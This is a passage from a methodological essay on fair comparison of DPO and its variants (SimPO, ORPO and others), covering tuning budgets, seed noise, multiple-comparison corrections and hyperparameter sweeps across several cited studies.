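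Giving each method the same number of tries avoids that problem. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which compared preference datasets, swept the same number of settings for each. But an equal number of tries doesn't tune two methods equally well if one has more settings that matter. Under the quadratic approximation of Lourie and colleagues, and ignoring seed noise, halving the remaining distance to the best possible score takes about twice as many random tries when two settings matter, and nearly three times as many when three do. SimPO has the margin $\gamma$ as well as $\beta$ and the learning rate, so it may need more tries than DPO to be equally well tuned. On the other hand, earlier research may already have narrowed the sensible ranges for an older method, and the number of tries doesn't include that work.

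Giving each method equal computing time accounts for how long its runs take. At the training times that Liao and colleagues measured, 96 hours would allow about 16 SimPO runs but only 12 DPO runs. This favors the faster method, which is reasonable if computing time matters to the user.

Which method scores higher can depend on whether both get the same number of tuning tries or the same amount of time. For example, a classifier can represent words with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, or ELMo, which computes one from the surrounding text. On a sentiment task, Tang and colleagues found ELMo better at every number of tries. Dodge and colleagues used the same task with a different classifier and plotted the scores against time. They report that training took 27 minutes with GloVe and 114 minutes with ELMo, so two hours is enough for four GloVe runs or one ELMo run. When the time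 allowed was under two hours, GloVe had the higher expected score.

Dodge and colleagues doubted that any simple method could make a comparison fair. But they pointed out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger budget would not have changed the result. A team can therefore make a win more convincing by giving the baseline more tries than its own method.

### Choosing the run on the test benchmark

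The example so far treats every score as exact. Real scores also depend on luck, so a search that picks the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose that 24 models are equally good and that chance shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of one point, roughly what Meng and colleagues estimated for an AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The highest of the 24 scores will then be almost two points too high on average. In practice the excess would be somewhat smaller, because all the models answer the same prompts and so share some of the luck. This excess ends up in the published result when a team picks its model by benchmark score. Picking the model on separate validation prompts and then running the benchmark once avoids the problem.

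Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this effect by searching over prompts while keeping the models fixed. They tested 11 models at four search budgets on mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When they chose the best prompt from a random search and scored it on the questions used to choose it, it scored an average of 3.06 points above their reference value. Only 21 of the 44 comparisons between tuned and default prompts gave the same winner as the reference.

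However, that reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, so part of the 3.06 points is a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one. When Zhang and colleagues chose the prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, its excess over the reference was 1.48 points with a single split and 2.25 points averaged over ten splits. Using the same questions to choose and score the prompt therefore probably accounts for between 0.8 and 1.6 of the 3.06 points.

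### Few seeds and many variants

Reporting the best of several seeds can also produce a false gain. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports the best of five seeds run with the best settings found in tuning, a practice taken from the developers of Tülu 3. This makes sense for a team that wants to release the strongest model it can, but in a comparison of methods it adds an average of 1.16 standard deviations of seed noise to the method's advantage over a baseline run with one seed.

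Averaging over seeds removes the bonus, but a reliable average can take many runs. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of runs per method is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gain and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one method's score across seeds. A gain as large as $\sigma$ takes 16 runs per method. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning after pretraining, $\sigma$ is about 5 points, so a 3-point gain takes 44 runs and a 2-point gain about 99. The error bar that usually accompanies a benchmark score is no substitute for $\sigma$, because it reflects only the limited number of test questions. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource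 Language* (2026), researchers reran one training recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as that error bar.

Testing many variants at once produces false winners even when each test has enough seeds. Suppose 19 variants are all exactly as good as DPO, and each faces an independent test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one differs "significantly" from DPO is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Li, who compared 19 variants with DPO, accordingly required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were really equal.)

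The correction reduces power. With 16 seeds per method and a true gain of one standard deviation, the chance of detecting the gain drops from 80 percent to about 43, and restoring it to 80 percent takes 30 seeds. With five seeds, the number Li used, the chance is below 10 percent. In that study ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which fails the corrected test, so whether ORPO is better remains open. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are positively correlated, although all 21 comparisons there passed anyway. Tests that share one DPO baseline are correlated in this way.

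No correction can account for variants that a team tried and left out of the paper. If the team tested ten versions of its loss and published only the best, readers do not know how many comparisons to correct for.

### Is ease of tuning a real advantage?

A defender of a new method could accept all of this and reply that most users cannot do 24 runs. For them, a method that works at almost any setting is more useful than one with a slightly better optimum that is hard to find. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument with two imaginary optimizers. One reaches the lowest loss but only in a narrow range of settings. The other does fairly well across a wide range, so it is the better choice for someone with few tries. The paper proposes treating the recommended distribution of settings as part of the method, so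 that the method's designers have to state it.

The argument has some support in preference optimization. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings, with DPO winning 47.5 percent of direct comparisons. When they compared each method's 75th-percentile run instead, DPO won only 44.3 percent. SimPO's lower sensitivity to hyperparameters may therefore benefit users. But the percentiles depend on the grid, so adding a few very poor values of $\beta$ would lower DPO's 75th percentile even though the method stayed the same.

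A budget curve can distinguish a method that is easier to tune from one that has a higher peak. If the new method is only easier to tune, its curve starts higher and the baseline catches up as the budget grows. If its peak is higher, a gap remains after both curves have flattened. In the worked example, the two methods share a single curve, and the 2.4-point gain is the difference between its height at five tries and at 24. Comparing methods at a few fixed budgets takes less compute than drawing full curves. The optimizer benchmark *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) does this, with a single run as its smallest budget. To draw the full curves, a team has to keep the score of every run, including the baseline's.

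## Parameter sweeps: how far one method's score moves with its settings

The worked example of two equally good methods assumed that scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of three points. A parameter sweep measures the real spread. A team uses one method to train the same starting model on the same data many times, changing only the settings, and scores every run. Any difference in score then comes from the settings or from chance.

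### DPO on five sizes of one model

Mahadik and colleagues swept DPO settings on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs. They tried the same nine combinations of learning rate (1e-6, 2e-6 or 4e-6) and $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04) on every size, then added settings in the regions that looked promising for each, for a total of 10 to 18 per model. Training and evaluation, including some smaller experiments, took 11,849 H100 GPU-hours.

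One of their measures was an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of a win. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of other chatbots, and the team fitted ratings to the results. A model rated $d$ points above another should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

At the 4B size, the choice of settings affected the score more than whether DPO was used. The best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best model would win 84.5 percent of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, which gives it a 73.3 percent chance of beating that checkpoint.

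The worst runs scored below the SFT checkpoint. If the 176 points are the best run's lead over SFT, the worst run was about 119 points behind SFT and would lose to it two times in three. A method that made no improvement on the SFT checkpoint would therefore still beat a DPO baseline trained with those settings.

The 295-point gap did not come from extreme settings. The learning rate and $\beta$ each varied eightfold across a grid of 16 settings, and the highest $\beta$, 0.08, was below Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1. But Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed, so some of the gap is luck. Even if all 16 settings were equally good, their ratings would span about 3.5 standard deviations of seed noise on average. For chance alone to produce 295 points, rerunning a setting with a new seed would have to change its rating by about 90 points on average, which seems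 far too much.

### Which score to tune on

Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss, the loss on held-out preference pairs, is a poor way to choose the best run when tuning a baseline. It can appeal to teams because it takes little compute to measure and keeps the test benchmark out of the decision. The study measured regret on a scale from 0, for the best run at a given model size, to 1, for the worst. The runs with the lowest validation loss had a mean regret of 0.50 on static benchmarks, which have fixed correct answers or rules, and 0.62 on chat benchmarks, where a model judges the responses. At 0.6B, the run with the lowest validation loss was the worst on chat.

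Part of the problem is that $\beta$ appears inside the DPO loss, so losses at different values of $\beta$ are not on the same scale. But even among runs with the same $\beta$, the correlation between validation loss rankings and overall benchmark rankings ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size. The team's earlier experiments used an optimizer to search for the lowest validation loss, with 20 runs per model size. The optimizer chose fairly good settings for static benchmarks, with a mean regret of 0.16, but worse ones for chat, with a mean regret of 0.39. A baseline tuned by validation loss could therefore be under-tuned even if the tuning is fully reported.

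Another problem with tuning on benchmarks is that the best settings differ between them. For the 8B model, the best learning rate was 4e-7 on chat benchmarks and 4e-6 on static ones. Rankings of the settings were mostly similar across the four chat benchmarks, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. They were hardly similar at all across the seven static benchmarks (−0.10 to 0.27), which test abilities as different as mathematics and truthfulness. If a paper tunes DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and also reports mathematics scores, its DPO baseline may not be well tuned for the mathematics comparison.

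### Borrowed settings and short runs

The best learning rate for chat was 8e-6 on the smallest Qwen3 model and 4e-7, a twentieth of that, on the three largest. Some of these values were at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie further out. Borrowing settings from another model size can be risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that, of the nine combinations tested at every size, the best for the 1.7B model was almost the worst for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997. The best combination for the 0.6B model did much better on the 8B model, with a regret of 0.287, although those two models are further apart in size.

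The best settings also changed with the data. The team repeated the nine combinations with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. At 0.6B the same combination was best on both datasets, but at 8B and 14B the best combination on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. On UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate in the grid worked best at every size. One reason may be that an epoch of UltraFeedback has only 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for the original data, and larger steps could make up for fewer updates. DPO settings copied from a paper that used different data may therefore be very bad ones.

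A team can find good settings without finishing every run. After 600 updates, about 30 percent of a full run, the ranking of settings already resembled the final ranking, with correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end. A team could train 15 settings for 30 percent of a run and finish only the best three, which would take the computing time of 6.6 full runs instead of 15. Stopping earlier is riskier. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation between the chat ranking and the final one was only 0.08 at 20 percent of training, compared with 0.72 at 30 percent.

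### Three methods on Phi-3 Medium

Ahrabian and colleagues swept the settings of DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, using roughly 86,000 GPU hours. LN-DPO is their own length-normalized version of DPO, which keeps the reference policy but divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. They trained on one dataset about safety and helpfulness, tested on prompts from another, and scored the responses with a reward model.

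At its best settings, DPO scored 1.6 on average, and LN-DPO and SimPO were within 0.05 points of it. DPO's best model beat the SFT model on 60.7 percent of prompts, compared with about 62 percent for LN-DPO and 64 percent for SimPO.

DPO fell behind when it was not run at the best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues describe a sharp drop in its performance between the best run and the 75th percentile, although its win rate against SimPO fell by only about three points. Perhaps more importantly, they note that many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model at all. They criticize the practice of comparing a tuned new method with a default baseline, though they did not count how many papers do this. In such a comparison, a single default run of DPO could easily be one of the failures.

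The sweep was itself uneven, covering 24 combinations of method-specific settings for SimPO but only five for DPO and six for LN-DPO. SimPO's small lead in best score could come from its larger grid, so it is safer to say that the three methods tied than that SimPO won.

The choice of values may also explain some of DPO's drop at the 75th percentile. DPO's $\beta$ varied 50-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5, while SimPO's $\beta$ varied 2.5-fold, from 1.0 to 2.5, and its $\gamma$ about threefold. Low values of $\beta$ worked better for DPO, so the high values probably produced many of the weak runs. Ahrabian and colleagues widened the ranges until scores leveled off or became erratic, which makes the choice less arbitrary. Still, SimPO may look more robust partly because its grid stayed close to values its developers had already found to work.

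Some papers still use a larger grid of settings for the new method than for the baseline. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of $\beta$ for DPO on each model, but 15 combinations of settings for its new method, N-DPO.

### The Apertus sweeps

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, swept DPO to choose a training recipe for their own models and had no new loss function to promote. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 runs of standard DPO on an 8B model, covering four learning rates, five values of $\beta$ and three batch sizes.

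The ten runs with the highest averages across 16 benchmarks were nearly tied, at 51.4 to 51.9. On AlpacaEval, one of the 16, the same ten runs scored from 31.4 to 44.4. (The judge was an open model, so these scores are not comparable with those in other papers.) The run with the highest average scored 37.7 on AlpacaEval, while another run, only 0.2 points lower on average, scored 44.4. Either would be a defensible DPO baseline, but a new method that scored 42 on AlpacaEval would beat the first by about four points and lose to the second by about two.

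Length-normalized DPO reached an average of 53.4, 1.4 points higher than the best standard run. A larger search does not explain this lead, since standard DPO had 60 runs and the length-normalized version only 22. But on AlpacaEval, the best length-normalized run scored 7.5 points lower than the best standard run. The method was also easy to get wrong, and six of the 16 settings in the main grid produced models no better than the SFT model. At a learning rate of 1e-6, $\beta = 25$ gave the best result overall, but values of 0.5, 2.5 and 5 gave no improvement. Ahrabian and colleagues had found most of their best length-normalized models at $\beta$ values between 1 and 2. Anyone who had used those values on Apertus at that learning rate would probably have concluded that length normalization does not work.

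A small change in learning rate reversed a ranking in a comparison by Xu and colleagues. They tested DPO on a fixed dataset against online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge labels them. Training on the fixed dataset raised the average score by 3.7 points over the SFT model. Online DPO did better at a learning rate of 5e-6, with a gain of 4.4 points, but worse at 1e-6 (3.3 points) and 1e-5 (3.2 points). Because of a software fault, the new responses in these runs came from the initial model instead of the current one. The runs therefore don't settle which approach is better, but they show that a paper that tried only one learning rate could have reported either result.

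The best online settings for the 8B model also failed on a 70B model. They shortened its average response from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered its coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a higher $\beta$ avoided the damage. But the harmful settings had the highest chat score of the three configurations tested, 15.7 against 10.7 and 9.2, so a team that looked only at chat benchmarks would have chosen them.

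### How large a gain has to be

Settings alone can't explain a gain that is larger than the baseline's shortfall, meaning the distance between the baseline's reported score and the best score that an equally thorough search would have found. The size of the shortfall depends on how the baseline was run, as a recent comparison makes clear. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, introduced a method that adjusts $\beta$ during training, and tested it and DPO on Llama-3-8B at five starting values of $\beta$. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

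| Starting β | DPO | LSC-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 22.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 15.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 8.6 |

The SFT model scored 6.8, so DPO at the highest $\beta$ did not improve on it. Qu and colleagues used the first row for their main result, which was the fairest choice and gave the smallest gain. If they had run both methods at DPO's usual default of 0.1, they could have reported a gain three times as large. Even the 3.5-point gain may be too large, because 0.01 was the lowest $\beta$ in the table, and Pan and colleagues found that 0.005 worked best for DPO on two other models.

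In this setup, tuning $\beta$ alone could explain a gain of up to 10.5 points (from 8.7 to 19.2) over a single DPO run at the default $\beta$. Many published gains on AlpacaEval 2 are smaller than that, including SimPO's 6.4 points on Mistral-7B. However, Meng and colleagues searched three values of $\beta$ for DPO, so their baseline is probably much less than 10.5 points below its best achievable score.

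Scores on other tasks are less sensitive to settings. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports DPO accuracies from 70.1 to 73.7 percent on a legal judging task as $\beta$ varied from 0.01 to 0.2. The final model's accuracy varied by about 0.6 points across three seeds. A five-point gain on this task would be more than $\beta$ could explain. For paraphrase detection, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the effects of the learning rate and $\beta$ as modest, so an even smaller gain might be meaningful.

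A single threshold for judging claimed gains would therefore be too strict for some comparisons and too lenient for others, partly because preference training affects some benchmarks more than others. In the Apertus sweep, AlpacaEval rose from 5.1 before DPO to more than 30 in each of the ten best runs, and it varied far more between those runs than the 16-benchmark average did. The model and data also determine whether a borrowed setting is nearly the best or nearly the worst. A useful threshold has to come from a sweep of the baseline on the same model, data and benchmark as the claimed gain.

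Papers sometimes sweep the new method when they should sweep the baseline. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), all 24 settings of a new method beat a fixed DPO model, with win rates from 52.9 to 64.4 percent. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one lucky setting of the new method, but it does not show whether the DPO model was well tuned. A 64.4 percent win rate corresponds to about 103 Elo points, and in the Qwen3 sweep, changing only the settings moved DPO's score by nearly three times as much. The models and judges differ, so the PLC-DPO baseline may have been well tuned. Checking this would require running the 24 settings on DPO instead.

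## Controlled comparisons of DPO and its variants

A sweep of one method shows how much its score can change, but not whether another method is better. Comparing methods requires training them from the same checkpoint, on the same data and in the same code, and scoring them in the same way. Three recent studies did this on a large scale, and they seem to disagree. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO and DPO score about the same once both are tuned. Li found SimPO to be the worst of 20 methods on a small model and the best of five on a larger one. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, put DPO in the top group, but their DPO is a different algorithm from the one in the other two studies.

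| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Li | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Models | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5B to 7B | Gemma 2B |
| Main tests | Chat | Grade-school mathematics | Summaries and dialogue |
| Settings per method | 7 to 36 (Llama 8B) | 1 | 27 per task |
| Learning rates | Up to four, 3e-7 to 1e-6 | 1e-6 | 1e-7, 1e-6, 1e-5 |
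| Training seeds | Not reported for chat | 5 | Not reported |

### ORPO in one stage and in two

In its original one-stage form, ORPO starts from a pretrained model and has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big), \qquad o(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is a length-normalized probability, the geometric mean over the tokens. The first term is the SFT loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second, the comparison of odds.

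Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the SFT term was redundant, because the second term already raises the probability of the chosen response. They therefore split the method in two, running SFT first and then training on the second term alone. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the data for both stages:

| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
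|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ORPO with SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT | ORPO with SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ORPO without SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Splitting ORPO into two stages raised its length-controlled win rate by 9.3 points, to about the level of DPO, although DPO stayed ahead on Arena-Hard. ORPO scored only 13.4 when it started from an SFT model but kept the SFT term in its loss, so the term also had to be removed. The original ORPO may therefore be a much weaker baseline for a new method than the two-stage version.

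Extra tuning does not explain why the two-stage version won, because it was tuned over only three learning rates, while the one-stage version was tuned over 24 combinations of learning rate, $\lambda$ and number of epochs. But one-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the highest $\lambda$ tried, so a wider search might have raised its score of 14.8.

The team also gave ORPO a $\beta$, which multiplies the difference in log-odds. The original loss has no such parameter, which is equivalent to fixing $\beta$ at 1. In a second set of experiments, tuning $\beta$ added 3.5 points to ORPO's length-controlled win rate and 8.3 points to that of ASFT, a related method. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2 percent. DPO scored 91.2 percent on that task, so most of ASFT's apparent inferiority came from leaving $\beta$ fixed.

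### Does any method beat DPO?

For their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an SFT model on about 208,000 conversations and then ran eight methods on about 61,000 preference pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, most of them with three or four learning rates. The best results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Top three runs, length-controlled mean |
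|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 26.2 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| NCA | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 20.3 |

The published paper describes these results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its introduction states that after tuning "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO", but its results section calls ORPO the best overall at this size. Among the first four methods in the table, DPO scores lowest on all three win rates.

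On the length-controlled rate, "similarly" is fair. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about one point. On the raw rate ORPO leads by 4.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, which is hard to call a tie. (ORPO's answers may simply have been longer, since the lead shrinks so much when the benchmark adjusts for length.)

The evidence that ORPO won is also weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 settings for ORPO and 18 for DPO, and ranked the runs on AlpacaEval 2 itself. ORPO's lead also depends on a single run, since ORPO fell behind DPO when they averaged each method's top three runs. The data support the more modest claim that the four methods were close and DPO was not ahead. In their summary for general readers, the researchers make neither claim about DPO or ORPO, and warn against declaring one method "simply best".

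DPO may even have been slightly under-tuned. It did best at a learning rate of 1e-6, the highest in the search. The team skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models because scores fell steadily as the rate dropped from 1e-6 to 5e-7. That trend was also a reason to try rates above 1e-6, but the team did not. SimPO had only seven runs at this size, all at one learning rate.

The methods were hardly distinguishable with the 3B model. All eight had length-controlled win rates between 10.3 and 11.4 percent, and seven of the eight scored between 90 and 93 percent on the Reddit summaries. Testing a new loss only in such a setting would probably show no difference, however well tuned the baseline was.

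### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The largest gap in the table separates the first four methods from the last four. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the score of the chosen response and the score of the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the other four as pointwise, because their losses contain separate terms for the two responses. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the scores, DPO and ASFT show the contrast:

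$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta r_w - \beta r_l\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta r_l).$$

On Llama 8B, the four pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more than the four pointwise methods on the length-controlled win rate. That lead is larger than under any of the other 69 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on all three win rates.

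The team's explanation is that raising both scores for a prompt by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore pushes the model to correct the general level of its scores for each prompt as well as to rank the responses, and a model of limited capacity may rank them less well as a result. In a simulation with tiny neural networks, the pointwise methods fell behind only when the data contained differences in level between prompts, and only at intermediate network sizes. The smallest networks could learn little with either loss, and the largest had more than enough capacity for both tasks.

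A better test keeps the score the same and changes only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. The team ran this test on mathematics problems with two other scores from the literature. On Qwen2.5-14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6 percent across six benchmarks with the first score, against 29.2 for the pointwise version, and 28.4 against 27.5 with the second. On the 7B model the gaps were only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

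Tuning could account for some of the 5.1-point gap on Llama 8B. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at 3e-7, the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower rate might have helped them. This is less of a concern on Mistral, where all four pairwise methods also did best at 3e-7, so a lower rate could help them just as much.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues proved that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the gradients of IPO and several other variants point in the same direction as DPO's. This helps explain why so many losses perform similarly. When $\beta$ is near zero, DPO's logistic function is close to one half for every pair, so each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with about equal force, whichever loss is used. The best values of $\beta$ on Llama 8B were small, 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. In practice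 the gradients match only approximately, because the scores grow during training and the losses then weight the pairs differently.

### Twenty losses at one setting

Li tested many more variants but tuned none of them. The study compares 20 losses, including DPO, on the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 Instruct, with five seeds each. The model generated the preference pairs from the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Li then measured accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems, without a judge model.

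None of the 19 variants significantly outperformed DPO in the corrected test. ORPO came closest, with 53.9 percent against DPO's 49.8. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2 percent. But on the 7B model, SimPO had the highest score of five methods, 85.8 percent against 83.9 for DPO and 76.4 for SFT. Li concluded that changes to the loss function matter very little, and that rankings from small models do not carry over to larger ones.

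Li compares the first conclusion with a 2018 study of image generators by Lucic and colleagues, which found that most variants of generative adversarial networks did not outperform the original under controlled conditions. Both fields have produced dozens of papers that each claimed an improvement. But if a study runs every variant at a single setting and one shows no improvement, we can't tell whether that variant is no better than the original or the setting did not suit it.

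Li says each variant ran with its published default settings, to reflect how practitioners work and to avoid a separate sweep for every method. But the table of settings lists a learning rate of 1e-6 for all eight main methods and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. That is not the published default for SimPO, whose developers recommended 2.0 to 2.5. The table does not cover the full set of 20 losses, but SimPO scored almost the same in both parts of the study (38.2 and 38.7), so it probably had the same settings in both.

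The shared settings may have suited DPO particularly well. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO for mathematics on the 7B model from the same family, 0.1 was the best of the six values of $\beta$ they tried. This would be the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a paper runs its baseline at settings chosen for the new method.

### Why SimPO came last, and then first

A $\beta$ of 0.1 is very small for SimPO, because SimPO multiplies $\beta$ by the average log-probability per token. For a response of 200 tokens, SimPO would need a $\beta$ of 20 to give each token's log-probability the same weight as DPO does at 0.1. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics sweep, SimPO did best at 20 on both the 7B and the 14B model. That was the highest value they tried, and 200 times the value in Li's table.

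In SimPO, $\beta$ affects how soon a pair that the model already ranks correctly stops contributing much to the gradient. The pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$, where $g$ is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's.

| Gap per token, $g$ | Weight at $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ (Li) |
|---|---|---|
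| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

At $\beta = 2$, pairs with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient. At $\beta = 0.1$, they keep almost their full weight, so the optimizer keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses that the model already considers very unlikely. SimPO has no reference policy to limit these updates, so they could well damage a small model.

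The result for AlphaPO, Li's second-worst variant at 41.7 percent, also fits this explanation. In its original form, AlphaPO also has no reference policy and uses length-normalized probabilities, so a $\beta$ suited to DPO would be on the wrong scale for it too. This evidence is only suggestive, because Li does not list the settings for AlphaPO. Still, it makes SimPO's margin less likely to be the sole cause of SimPO's poor result, because AlphaPO as Gorbatovski and colleagues define it has no margin.

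SimPO's first place at 7B has a different cause. The main scores in the study require the answer in an exact format. Li also reports accuracy under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, and there SimPO drops from first to fourth:

| Method, 7B model | Exact format | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

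The looser rule gives SimPO a lower score, possibly because the model states its answer in the required format and then writes other numbers, which the rule picks up instead. Li recognizes that formatting contributes to the reversal and suggests that training without a reference policy makes a model better at formatting.

Under the flexible rule, SimPO scores lowest of the preference methods at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, so it does not go from worst to best. SFT instead drops from first at 1.5B to last at 7B. Even under the exact rule, SimPO leads DPO at 7B by only 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 from the number of test problems alone. Each score is also effectively from a single run, because a software fault kept the seed from changing the order of the data.

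Li reports a further reversal on MATH, a set of harder problems, where the 1.5B SimPO model rose from last to second, but the order of the methods there is close to random. All five scored between 26.5 and 27.0 percent, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

The next table compares SimPO with DPO across the two studies. Positive numbers mean that SimPO scored higher.

| Study | Model and test | SimPO's $\beta$ | SimPO minus DPO |
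|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 20 | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 20 | −1.5 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K, exact format | 0.1 | −11.5 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, exact format | 0.1 | +2.0 |
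| Li | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, flexible | 0.1 | −4.0 |

The tuned results are much closer together than Li's. On chat, SimPO and DPO are about equal. On mathematics, SimPO does somewhat worse even after a very thorough search. If that search covered every combination of learning rate, $\beta$ and margin, it tried 264 settings for SimPO and 24 for DPO. SimPO's weakness on mathematics is therefore probably not due to too little tuning, although its best $\beta$ was at the edge of the range. The gap seems to be a few points rather than eleven.

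A direct check would be to train SimPO with five seeds at $\beta = 2$ and five at $\beta = 20$. A SimPO run at 1.5B took 14 minutes on one H100, which Li prices at about three dollars an hour, so the ten runs would cost about seven dollars. If SimPO's accuracy rose to within a few points of DPO's, the one significant result among the 19 comparisons would be due to settings.

### What five seeds can detect

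Li states that five seeds give 80 percent power to detect a difference of at least one percentage point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds, so 0.8 standard deviations would be about 1.8 points, not one.

If the other method's scores vary as much as DPO's, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level with five seeds per method has about a 10 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference and a 20 percent chance of detecting a 1.8-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference with 80 percent power would take about 80 seeds per method. With five seeds, the true difference has to be about 4.6 points to reach the same power, or nearly eight points under the stricter threshold for 19 comparisons.

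ORPO leads DPO by 4.1 points, but the confidence interval at the corrected level runs from about two points worse than DPO to about ten points better. The result is consistent with no gain and also with a larger gain than most papers claim for a new method. DPOP, another variant, leads by 3.9 points with similar uncertainty.

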